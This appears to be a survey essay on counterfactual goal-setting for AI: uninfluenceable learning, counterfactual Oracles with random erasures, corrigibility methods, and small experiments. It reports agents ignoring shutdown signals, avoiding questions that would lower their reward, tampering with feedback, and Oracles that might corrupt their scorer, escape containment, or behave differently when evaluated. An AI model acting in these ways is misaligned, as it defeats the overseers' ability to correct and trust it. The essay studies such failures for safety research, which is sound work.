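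Armstrong and colleagues also prove that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average goals, provided that the set of possible environments is large enough. But the matching process can give strange goals. In the version of the career example with independent parents, if both parents would say "banker", it gives the child the goal of maximizing one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent would recognize as their advice.

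### The same rule in causal diagrams

Later work expresses the rule in causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how an agent's actions can affect the things it is rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues draw the actual world beside the world under the default policy, and judge what happens in the first by the goal that people would have set in the second. No chain of arrows leads from the agent's actions to that goal, so, under their assumptions, the agent has no reason to interfere with the actual goal-setting process except to learn more about the counterfactual one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend this to any part of the world that is hard to write a goal for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's political beliefs. Their agent counts the effects of its actions along every causal path except those that run through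 the protected part, which it treats as it would have been under a default. The method keeps people safe only if side effects are unlikely to harm that part, and in a simulated recommendation system, users' tastes drifted even when an untrained program chose articles at random. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have preferences free of influence to protect, because people form preferences through interaction, including being asked about them. They would limit an AI's influence relative to a baseline policy instead of trying to remove it.

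None of this stops an AI from influencing people when the uninfluenced goal favors doing so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a very similar rule, under which each moment is judged by the preferences a person would have had then if the AI had done nothing. In one of its examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could push him into that life, but he would then hate it. Under the rule, the AI should push him, because without its influence he would still want to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues also object that the rule gives up the benefit of an AI helping people improve their preferences beyond what they would have reached alone. In the blocked-signal version, the counterfactual humans could deal with both problems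 by writing down which kinds of influence they would accept, but only if they thought to do so.

### Instructions, and the comparison with Christiano

Armstrong's counterfactual do-what-I-mean applies the same rule to an instruction in ordinary language. If the instruction is "increase human happiness", u might measure pleasant feelings and v life satisfaction. The AI weights each reading by the probability that a pure learning algorithm would have chosen it, and gains nothing by favoring the one that is easier to satisfy.

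The AI researcher Jessica Taylor asked what this added to Christiano's definition, and Armstrong answered that his version did not need such an ideal setup. The probabilities in the formula could come from Christiano's emulated person just as well as from a laboratory with a broken wire, and the rest of the calculation would not change. The two definitions differ in how hard those probabilities are to estimate.

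That depends on the question. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, a commenter separates narrow values, such as having a nice time at the moment and being in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. The commenter argues that ambitious values probably don't exist in enough detail until people have reflected on them at length. Armstrong replies that narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious learning depends much more on the details of the counterfactual. His answer to Taylor is therefore convincing for a note that people could write in an hour. But if they have to settle the long-term future, the AI must predict a long process of reflection under either proposal, so his answer doesn't resolve Taylor's doubt.

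The same commenter wondered why anyone would use such a process to determine values. If we trust it to determine how valuable each outcome is, we could also trust it to determine what the AI should do, and the two questions seem about equally hard.

### Corrections the AI has no reason to follow

People often discover what they want from a machine by watching it do something they don't want. A weakness of the rule is that it ignores these discoveries. If people change their minds about the note only because they saw the AI behave badly, the change doesn't count, since they would have seen no such behavior in the world without the AI. A change counts only if it also happens in that world.

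Taylor illustrated the point with shutdown in the comments on Armstrong's 2017 post. Suppose the AI should shut down if people would have shut it down had it done nothing. Only impatient people would switch off an idle AI, so the AI's task is to find out whether people are impatient. A shutdown signal matters only as evidence of their patience, and in some cases, Taylor wrote, the AI "will just ignore the shutdown signal". Armstrong agreed. More generally, Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while the AI runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance.

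One reply is that a protest is still evidence. Suppose the AI has begun plan A, and the staff are three times as likely to object if the people without the AI would have chosen v. Their objection raises the probability of v from 0.3 to about 0.56. Plan B now scores 6.75 and plan A about 4.4, so the AI changes course if it still can. This works as long as the AI understands what the protest reveals. But an AI with a mistaken model of people, which is when correction is most needed, may explain the protest away.

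The counterfactual humans could also write that the AI should obey corrections from the people in the actual world. But this would again give the AI a reason to influence what those people say, unless the instruction rules that out.

Other replies change the design of the agent. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the AI should plan as if its way of learning goals would never change. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that way of learning. If the counterfactual goal caused trouble, people could make the AI follow whichever goal is currently installed in it, and keep updating that goal.

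Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that a default policy doesn't help if people are meant to have control in the actual world, and propose what they call a causal counterfactual. People operate a switch between goals, but a random device sometimes sets it instead. The AI's reward counts only the cases where the device set the switch. Because the AI cannot influence the device, it has no motive to influence the setting. It also cannot tell who or what set the switch, so it obeys every setting. The random ID checks at the concert venue work on the same principle. The method fails if the AI learns to recognize when the device set the switch.

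*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a more recent method, in which the AI values its actions as if no correction could reach it but still accepts the corrections that do. The AI can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. It estimates how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused, and receives that amount as its reward whether or not it refuses. A small bonus for accepting updates makes accepting the better choice. Suppose a plan is worth 10 when completed, unplugging the off-switch first would reduce that by 1, and the bonus is 0.1. If the AI accepts updates, it receives 10.1 for running the plan with the switch in place and 9.1 for unplugging the switch first, so it leaves the switch alone and lets people use it.

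Hudson's AI considers only its immediate reward, which already includes the estimate of long-term value, so it has no reason to preserve its goal for later. The method applies to any goal that does not value preventing updates for its own sake, which could include a goal taken from the blocked world. In practice, interfering with the update channel must leave the AI worse off. Of these replies, Hudson's seems the most promising supplement to the rule, because it does not depend on how the AI interprets a protest or on a device that the AI must never recognize.

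### Putting u and v on one scale

The rule, as stated so far, adds u to v without fixing how much of one is worth how much of the other. Doubling every value of a utility function does not change the preferences it represents. But in the example, doubling v makes plan B produce 24 units and score 7.2, so the AI drops plan A even though nobody's wishes have changed.

Adding a constant to v, by contrast, does not change the order of the policies. If someone adds 100 to every value of v, every policy's score rises by 0.3 × 100 = 30, because the probabilities are assumed not to depend on π. If the AI could rewrite the paper, the extra 100 would give it another reason to write "v".

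The career example, with 10 points for a banker and 1 for a doctor, has the same problem. A child who cannot find out which goal is right and can pursue only one career should choose banking unless the child is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure that the answer is "doctor".

Designers could rescale each goal so that the worst result the AI can achieve counts as 0 and the best as 1. Plan A then scores 0.7 and plan B 0.3, and doubling v changes nothing. But the exchange rate now depends on the AI's abilities. If the AI discovers a way to produce 100 units of v, the score for plan B's 12 units falls from 1 to 0.12, and this could change which of two plans ranks higher even if neither has anything to do with the discovery. The counterfactual humans could instead fix the unit in their note, for example by giving set values to two familiar outcomes. This works if every goal they might have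 written ranks those two outcomes the same way.

Carroll and colleagues propose a test that needs no common scale, because it never compares scores across sets of preferences. A policy passes if it scores at least as high on every set as the AI doing nothing. The AI then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy beats on one set without scoring lower on another. If doing nothing produces no u and no v, plans A and B both pass, and the test does not settle which to pick. If plan A would also destroy a single unit of v, it fails, however unlikely v is to be the answer. Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

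The scale matters less as the AI becomes more certain of the answer. Once it is 99 percent sure of u, plan B would overtake plan A only if someone multiplied v by more than 80.

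## Experiments with systems that learn only from unread answers

The rule for computing a goal assumes that the AI can predict what people would have done without it. No published experiment appears to have tested this with a goal drawn from a whole counterfactual society. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers tested systems built on related principles, including a network that forecast company profits and an agent that asked its parents for career advice. These systems were tiny by today's standards, and more recent work is mainly theoretical.

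### Paying a forecaster only for answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed a counterfactual Oracle that answers questions about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. They make the worst-case assumption that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that it would value release above everything else. Shutting the Oracle down before anyone saw its answers would remove its reason to manipulate people, but also its reason to answer well.

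Their solution is to hide a few answers at random. Most of the time the Oracle gives its answer o, receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read o. Occasionally an erasure event E hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits until the true value of F is known, and rewards the Oracle for its accuracy. The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same design as a coin toss between two modes. In "read mode" the answer can affect the world, but the reward is always zero. In "reward mode" the reward depends on the world, but the answer can't affect it. The Oracle therefore never gains by using its answer to change the world.

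The scoring rule has to be *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)². Let m stand for E(F | E), the expected value of F if the erasure happens. (E followed by brackets is an expectation, and E alone is the erasure.) The expected reward is then

E(R) = −P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (m − o)²].

The variance, Var(F | E), measures how unpredictable F is after an erasure. Since nobody reads o in that case, neither the variance nor m depends on o. The Oracle controls only the last term, which is smallest when o = m, so its best answer is E(F | E). For example, if F is equally likely to be 0 or 10 after an erasure, answering 5 gives an expected squared error of 25, while answering 6 gives 26 and answering 10 gives 50. The probability of an erasure scales the reward without changing which answer is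 best.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove this for a family of rules, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex function (its graph curves upwards). The expected score is the height, at m, of the line that touches the graph at o. This line lies below the graph everywhere except where it touches, so the Oracle again does best by answering m. If g is also increasing, the Oracle can name the most probable item on a list and give its probability, because more probable items earn higher expected scores.

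As with the blocked signal, the AI must have no control over the chance event. Under the squared-error rule, an erased answer earns a reward of at most zero, and usually less, while a published answer always earns zero. An Oracle that could tamper with the device would therefore prevent erasures to increase its reward.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company i earns a baseline profit of 26 − i, so the first company earns 25 and the last earns nothing. If investors and customers see the forecast, they react to it, and the profit becomes 70 percent of the baseline plus 60 percent of the forecast. For example, a company with a baseline of 6 and a published forecast of 6 earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

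The Oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's number as input and returned a forecast, and it learned only from the erased episodes. Its squared error on those episodes fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts stayed above zero. Under the profit formula, a network that has learned every baseline will be wrong about a published forecast by 30 percent of the baseline. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts is about 19.

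The error on published forecasts is intended, because the Oracle is supposed to predict what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. A network trained to be accurate on published forecasts would learn to output 10.5 for the company with a baseline of 6, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This forecast would be exactly right, but only because publishing it had raised the profit.

However, the answer 6 is of little use to an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that anyone who reads an answer is not in a world where they never learn it, so the counterfactual answer can describe the wrong world. In Heitzig's example, a startup founder asks how likely the startup is to succeed, and 10, 80 and 90 percent would each become correct if announced. An Oracle that picks one of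 these is therefore choosing the startup's chance of success. Heitzig proposes that the Oracle instead report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed rule, which leaves it nothing to choose. One version of the rule gives the whole range from 10 to 90 percent, which is impartial but not very informative.

The objection is much weaker when the answer defines an AI's goal. The designers then want to know what people would have decided without the AI, so it doesn't matter if they would decide differently after hearing the prediction.

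The experiment was also a very easy test. The network had only 26 numbers to learn and could not plan, so it could not have manipulated anybody, whatever its reward. The result confirms that the training signal leads a simple learner to the right quantity. The experiment did not test whether a system that can plan would also come to care only about that signal.

### Agents that avoid asking

Armstrong and colleagues tested agents that learn a goal and act on it, using the example of the child who asks a parent about careers. The agent moves on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of its start, the mother is two squares east, some money is to the north and a stethoscope is to the south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if the right career is banker, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 if it is doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1.

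A standard agent adopts the career named by whichever parent it asks first. Until it asks, it counts each career's reward at half value. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever career the mother would name if it followed a default policy of walking straight to her, even if it never does. Armstrong and colleagues trained both agents with Q-learning, which estimates from trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring, and ran it 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the expected score of each agent's best policy, first as the standard agent would score it and then according to the mother's answer.

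| What the parents would say | Standard agent, own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks to her and back before taking the money because only hearing her answer changes its goal. In the second case, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent avoids them. As long as it doesn't ask, the money still counts for half of 10, so it goes north and collects the money, even though either parent's advice would make it worthless. In the third case, it asks the father because he is closer, and pursues the wrong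 career whenever the mother would have disagreed with him.

The counterfactual agent was almost certain to do better in this comparison, because Armstrong and colleagues defined correctness by that agent's own goal. The standard agent's mistakes are more informative, because they show that even a very simple learner will refuse to ask a question when the answer would lower its score. The experiment did not test how well an agent can infer what people would say, because its designers specified in advance how the mother's answer depended on the environment. An AI that takes its goal from the blocked world would have to work this out from evidence about real people.

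*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a related idea in a more realistic setting, a simulated three-dimensional room where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks stores each agent's feedback, and the agent can push the blocks. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered with its feedback in 78 percent of episodes and earned an average of 1.0 from apples. An agent whose rewards did not depend on the blocks earned 14.8.

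In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks for feedback on the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the undeserved reward goes to whichever action it asked about, so on average training does not favor tampering. Uesato and colleagues point out that counterfactual Oracles rely on a similar separation, because no answer that people read serves as training feedback.

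The best decoupled agent tampered with its feedback in 6 percent of episodes, the same rate as the agent with secure rewards, and earned 13.7. Decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement, because an agent that learned from approval of each action without decoupling tampered in 18 percent of episodes and earned 13.4. The proof that decoupling works assumes that tampering raises the feedback for every possible question by the same amount. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment involved no human judgment.

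### Real erasures and what they cost

A counterfactual Oracle can learn only when its answer is actually erased and then scored. Armstrong reminded entrants to a contest for good Oracle questions that every question needs an automatic way to check the answer. For example, if people ask whether a medical treatment will work, the Oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure.

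According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best questions for a counterfactual Oracle asked what humans would have achieved if they had done a difficult task themselves. People then have to do the task only when the Oracle's answer is erased, and otherwise they can read the prediction.

A note that people could write within an hour also fits this format. The staff could ask an Oracle for the probability that their note will name the goal u. After an erasure, they would write the note without having seen the prediction, and the automatic system would record F as 1 if the note named u and 0 otherwise. A proper scoring rule would reward the Oracle for giving the right probability.

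Learning this way can take a long time, even for short forecasts. Suppose a team asks 100 questions a week, each about the following week, and erases one answer in a hundred. It will collect about 52 scored answers a year, so it needs almost ten years to collect 500. It can collect them faster by erasing half the answers, but then it goes without half the forecasts.

Medicine has the same trade-off. When doctors treat patients with high risk scores, fewer of those patients fall ill, so a new score fitted to the results underestimates the danger. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose giving a random group of patients no score and refitting the model on them. Refitting on patients who received a score but no treatment isn't enough. For pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the researchers considered 400,000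 pregnancies over five years and estimated the best size for the group without scores at 10,271 (90 percent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6 percent of the pregnancies. Doctors would have to decide without the score whether to give these women aspirin, which lowers the risk. The calculation used published figures and synthetic data, and the researchers did not try the method on patients.

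Holdout groups work because doctors can withhold a score from one patient while giving it to another. But there is only one society, so everybody would have to do without the AI until society made its decision to show what it would decide without the AI. If people needed 300 years to settle what they wanted, the AI's first prediction could not be checked for 300 years, however frequent the erasures were. The designers could train an AI on notes that people write after an hour, a day and a week, and hope that its accuracy carries over to longer deliberation, but no erasure would ever test those longer-term predictions, which matter most.

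Holtman avoids real erasures by applying his method of planning in an altered world model to Oracles. People always see a blank screen in the model but read every answer in reality, so no forecast is lost. Because the Oracle's data come from reality, Holtman points out, it must predict how people react to a blank screen without any record of one. He suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would. This is reasonable for routine forecasts but less convincing for a failed launch, because people who have just watched an important machine fail to start may behave quite differently from people who have read about something else.

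For some questions, users can ask for forecasts conditional on their own response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if a forecast puts the probability of many Covid cases above one half. Cases are low with distancing and high without it, so any single forecast turns out wrong. A pair of forecasts, one for each policy, is correct whichever policy the government chooses. What people would decide if the AI never started is also a conditional question, but the AI does start, so its forecast for the case where it doesn't is never scored.

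### Containing the system while it learns

The counterfactual Oracle also has to be secure before it has finished learning. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, but a machine still records it, tracks F and gives the reward. A sufficiently capable Oracle might score higher by corrupting that machine than by forecasting well, and people could not check for this because they have agreed not to look. The Oracle also needs some time to think before it shuts down, and might use that time to copy itself elsewhere. On this view, the design replaces the risk of people being manipulated with the risk that a single overlooked flaw in the scoring machine or the container lets the Oracle cheat or escape.

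One reply is that the scoring machine can be very simple. It can read F from a source chosen in advance and compare two numbers, which gives an Oracle much less to exploit than a human reader would. This helps as long as the Oracle has no other way of influencing the source. If it could trade shares, for example, it could move the price it was supposed to predict.

Another reply is that an Oracle has nothing to gain from surviving if it cares only about its score on the present question. But rewarding a system for one question at a time does not guarantee that training will produce an Oracle like that. If the Oracle also cared how well later versions of itself did on similar questions, it would have a reason to escape and help them.

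A published answer could still do harm by accident, even though nothing in the training favors harmful answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests having a second copy of the AI judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would be dangerous. The second copy does not alter the first copy's prediction.

Random erasures have two advantages over the seemingly simpler approach of training the system in isolation and stopping its learning before anyone uses it. They keep supplying new training data as the world changes, and they prevent the system from behaving well in training but not in use, provided that the device decides on the erasure after the system has committed itself to an answer. The second advantage has become more important because, as *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) notes, there is evidence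 that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior.

Bengio and colleagues want to train an AI in containment in a way that makes it unlikely to develop preferences at all, whereas earlier work on Oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence. Their Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published answers never influence its training. The data distinguish a claim from the fact that somebody made it, so the Predictor treats people's expressions of their goals as evidence to explain and does not imitate them.

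They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, assuming that dangerous Predictors are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training favors them. The design is not yet complete, because they state what the data labeling must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

Such a Predictor can learn without erasures. But if designers used it to predict what people would decide after a chance event stopped the AI from starting, its data would contain no examples of that event, so it would have to extrapolate from how people behave in ordinary circumstances.

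## What a very improbable event does to beliefs

An AI that takes its goal from the blocked world has to predict what people would do just after an event they had almost ruled out. Designers make the event's probability, ε, small so that they will almost certainly get their AI, but a smaller ε makes the failure look stranger to anyone who sees it. The AI also has to assume that the failure happened when it works out what the blocked world is like, and assuming something so improbable can distort its other beliefs.

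### How people explain a one-in-a-million failure

Suppose the engineers have calculated that the gas will block the signal one time in a million, and on launch day it does. Armstrong and Levinstein expect people to question the calculation and then, quite likely, to try again. Questioning it would be reasonable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

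P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be far more likely that the report was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred. The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

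The same arithmetic applies to the wire. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the engineers made a serious mistake about the gas, and that the wire fails one time in ten if they did. The probability of a failure caused by a mistake is then one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the probability of a failure with a sound calculation. After the failure, the staff should be about 99 percent sure that somebody made a mistake. If the engineers had aimed for a failure rate of one in a hundred, the staff should be only about 1 percent sure.

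A mistake about the gas would not matter much by itself. But the same laboratory built the AI, and if its figure for a simple wire seems to be wrong by a factor of a hundred thousand, the people there may wonder what else they got wrong. They might write that nobody should ever run the AI. This would be a sensible instruction for them but a poor one for the actual laboratory, where the wire worked.

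People may also overreact to news they had thought very unlikely, and the economist Pietro Ortoleva cites a good deal of experimental evidence that they do. His *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010) describes a person who has several theories of the world and acts on the most probable one. If the news had a probability above some threshold under that theory, the person keeps the theory and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. If the probability was below the threshold, the person reconsiders all the theories, works out how probable each one is now, and adopts the most probable. For example, an investor whose economic model made a financial crisis almost impossible might abandon the model after a crisis.

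An engineer with a threshold of one in a thousand would update her beliefs as usual after a one-in-a-hundred failure, but after a one-in-a-million failure she would choose again among whole accounts of what the project is and who is running it. Ortoleva's model does not set the threshold, which presumably differs from person to person.

*Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (Nielsen and Ninomiya, 2007) proposed using this effect deliberately, to test a theory in which the future production of Higgs particles reaches back in time and prevents itself. The physics laboratory CERN would draw a card before running its new collider. Almost every card would allow normal use, but a card with a probability of about five in a million would close the machine. Nielsen and Ninomiya wanted the odds to be this long because people could explain away an ordinary accident as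 bad luck or bad diplomacy, whereas such a draw would be hard to explain without their theory. Someone who had given the theory one chance in a million, and thought that it guaranteed the draw, should give it about one chance in six after that card was drawn.

The designers of a blocked signal want the opposite. Their failure should be so ordinary that nobody revises a theory because of it.

Christiano raised the problem in a reply to Armstrong's 2015 post on counterfactuals, using the earlier scenario in which a button sets off explosives that destroy the AI. If the button almost always works, an AI that plans for the case where the button fails has to predict what people do next. Christiano thought that without careful measures they would "probably panic and turn off the machine anyway". This worried him more than the problem with the AI's own beliefs, because the AI's behavior would depend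 heavily on what people do in situations that almost never arise.

### Armstrong's two-stage switch

Armstrong's answer is to give people a dull explanation for the failure. The start signal first goes through a stage Y, which lets it pass with probability 0.99, and then through the original stage X, which lets it pass with probability 1 − ε. If the signal fails, people cannot tell which stage blocked it. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the probabilities are

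P(stage Y blocks the signal) = 0.01

P(it passes Y and stage X blocks it) = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00000099

P(stage Y blocked it | the AI is off) = 0.01 / 0.01000099 ≈ 0.9999.

The staff therefore assume that the ordinary one-in-a-hundred event caused the failure, even in the world where the one-in-a-million event has happened. The AI still takes its goal from the world where stage X blocked the signal, but the people there behave as if stage Y had blocked it. Armstrong adds that people take a one-in-a-hundred chance seriously enough to prepare for it. They might commit in advance to leaving the AI off for a while, which they would hardly bother to do for a one-in-a-million chance.

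With the switch, the AI stays off in about one launch out of a hundred, however small ε is, so the designers lose the near-certainty that the AI will run, which made a tiny ε attractive. If they accept that loss, a single stage with ε = 0.01 would seem to do the same job, since people would react to its failures in the same way and the AI would never have to reason about a one-in-a-million event.

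Two stages make more sense for a laboratory whose launches already fail one time in a hundred because of faulty power supplies or loose connectors. Such faults are a plausible explanation for a failed launch, but they are a bad basis for defining the counterfactual world because they are more common in badly run laboratories. Stage X supplies clean noise for the definition instead. The explanation works only if the staff cannot rule out those faults by testing the equipment.

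### If the staff know how the switch works

The switch does not require anyone to lie. The figure of 0.9999 follows from the design, so staff who know both probabilities will reach it on their own. They only have to not know which stage blocked this signal, much as patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. In the world where stage X blocked the signal, the staff are wrong about the cause even though nobody misled them.

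Keeping them ignorant may be difficult. Engineers like to know why a machine failed. If they open the device and find that stage Y let the signal through, they will be as alarmed as if the device had only one stage. The two stages therefore have to leave identical traces, or the device has to destroy its own records. An agreement not to look might last an hour, but probably not through years of deliberation.

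Staff who know the design know that the AI will ignore their note unless stage X blocked the signal. A careful writer might therefore assume that it did when deciding what to write, just as a voter might reason that her vote matters only in a tie and ask what she could infer about the candidates from a tie. If the noise in stage X is independent of everything else, the writer learns nothing from this assumption and should write the same note as before. If she has doubts about the noise, the switch no longer protects her from them.

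Another problem is that the staff know that when the signal gets through, the AI tries to work out what they would write after a failure, possibly by simulating them in detail. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that predicted people who see something very unlikely in reality, but certain in a simulation, have strong evidence that they are simulated. The two-stage switch does little to solve this problem. Suppose the staff think there is a one in ten chance that a running AI would simulate them closely enough that the simulated people would have experiences like theirs. A simulated failure then has a probability of about 0.1 and a real one about 0.01, so on one way of reasoning they should be about 91 percent sure that they are inside the AI's calculation. Philosophers disagree about whether people should count possible copies of themselves like this, and an AI might predict a note without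 simulating anybody, but the staff could still find the argument convincing.

For many uses of prediction, this suspicion would spoil the result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a company run by simulating interviews with a successful chief executive, who might notice what his answers are for and behave unpredictably. The counterfactual humans are in a better position because they already know they are writing for an AI in another world. If they suspect they are part of its calculation, they could take more care over the note. They could also stop caring about their own future, which they are supposed to be weighing, or try to bargain with whoever is running the simulation.

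### What the AI infers from the failure

Christiano's other objection is that the AI conditions on an extremely unlikely event when it reasons about the blocked world. This shifts probability towards *sceptical hypotheses*, on which the world is radically different from how it appears. For example, physics might be wrong in some way that affects the gas, or the world might be a simulation whose operators wanted the launch to fail.

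Let δ (delta) be the probability, before the launch, of a sceptical hypothesis that makes the failure certain. On the ordinary view of the world, the failure has probability ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the sceptical hypothesis given the failure is

P(sceptical | ¬X) = δ / (δ + (1 − δ)ε) ≈ δ / (δ + ε).

Nobody knows what δ is, so these numbers are only illustrations. If δ is 10⁻⁹ and ε is 10⁻⁶, the sceptical hypothesis ends up with a probability of about 0.001. If the designers cut ε to 10⁻¹², that probability rises to about 0.999, and the AI takes its goal almost entirely from a bizarre world in which the hypothesis is true.

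Earlier, ε canceled out of the distribution over blocked worlds only because the noise had the same chance of blocking the signal whatever else was true. That condition no longer holds once we consider a sceptical hypothesis under which the failure has probability 1 instead of ε. The designers can make the gas independent of everything in the laboratory, but the chance of failure still depends on whether they are right about gases.

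More ordinary suspicions, such as sabotage, have a much higher δ. If the chance that a saboteur blocks the signal is one in 100,000, the AI should be about 91 percent sure of sabotage after a one-in-a-million failure. The people in that world are still recognizably like the actual staff, though probably frightened. Their note has some value, whereas a note from a world controlled by a simulation's operators might contain anything.

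Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom has put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20 percent, and that the philosopher David Chalmers has suggested roughly 25 percent. If δ were that high, even ε = 0.01 would be far too small. But in a simulation that follows the ordinary laws of physics, the signal fails just as rarely as in the real world, so the failure is no evidence for such a simulation. Only simulations whose operators would interfere with this wire count towards δ. If the chance of being in a simulation is 20 percent and the chance that its operators would block this signal is one in a billion, δ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The probability that operators would block the signal is very uncertain, though a launch that decides the goal of a powerful AI is a more likely target than most events.

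*Conditioning Predictive Models* applies the same reasoning to an AI that learns to predict observations. Such a predictor gives some probability to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret and being able to fake whatever users ask the predictor to suppose. If users ask it to suppose an event less probable than that, they should expect the prediction to come from a world that the superintelligence controls. The superintelligence should not be able to control a true random number generator, but the predictor may give some probability to the generator not being truly random. The threshold below which an event is too improbable to suppose safely depends on the predictor's probabilities, not the users', and users may have trouble finding out what the predictor's probabilities are. The threshold is lower if the superintelligence would have to guess which event users will choose.

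A small probability of a bizarre world need not do much damage. With a weight of 0.001, the goal from such a world hardly affects the AI's choice between u and v, provided that all goals use a common scale from 0 to 1. Without that limit, a note that assigned ten million units to some pointless act would outweigh plan A's 7 units many times over.

### Writing known physics into the goal

One response is to make the AI so confident in its model of the world that it rules out sceptical hypotheses. Christiano warned that this can go wrong quickly. If such an AI found real evidence that its model was false, it would have to explain the evidence as an enormous coincidence.

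Armstrong suggested changing the AI's goal instead. To stop it from acting on the chance that it was in a simulation, he proposed that it should value human flourishing only in a universe that roughly obeys the known laws of physics. The definition would include how long that universe will last and how fast information can travel in it. A simulation detailed enough to meet this definition would be indistinguishable from the real world, and Armstrong counted the people in it as real moral subjects, so he was content for the AI to care about them.

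An AI with this goal gains nothing from its actions in any world that breaks the known laws of physics, so it would treat every apparent miracle as an unlikely quantum fluke, even if a voice spoke from every electron in the universe. To make the AI less helpless in such worlds, Armstrong proposed multiplying the utility of each world w by a realism factor r(w), which is close to 1 for plausible worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones. The AI could then act sensibly in a strange world once it had enough evidence that it lived in one, but it would not plan for one in advance. He also wanted utility to have an upper limit that the AI could approach fairly easily, so that a tiny chance of a vast reward could not dominate its choices.

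If the AI cannot alter r(w) by its own actions, the factor has the same effect as lowering the prior probability of unrealistic worlds. The factor is therefore easy to adapt to the blocked world, where the worry is about which world supplies the answer rather than the world in which the AI acts. The designers would apply it to the probabilities of the counterfactual worlds, replacing δ with rδ. In the bad case above, with δ = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 10⁻¹², a factor of 10⁻⁵ lowers the probability of the sceptical hypothesis from 99.9 percent to about 1 percent.

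Armstrong accepted that every version of this has drawbacks. An AI that discounts simulations will make mistakes if it is in one. With a factor of 10⁻⁵, it needs evidence 100,000 times stronger than it otherwise would before it acts as if it is in a simulation, and by then it may have ignored a warning from the people who can switch the simulation off. The designers might also be wrong about physics. A realism factor written in 1850 would have penalized the real world because it contains radioactivity.

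Intervening on the signal instead of conditioning on the failure avoids some of these problems, because the sceptical hypothesis then keeps its original probability. Pearl's formula divides the hypothesis's joint probability with the failure, δ × 1, by P(¬X | past), which is 1 under that hypothesis. The result is δ, however small ε is. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual Oracle with a *twin network*, which suits this approach and in which the actual and counterfactual worlds share the same background facts.

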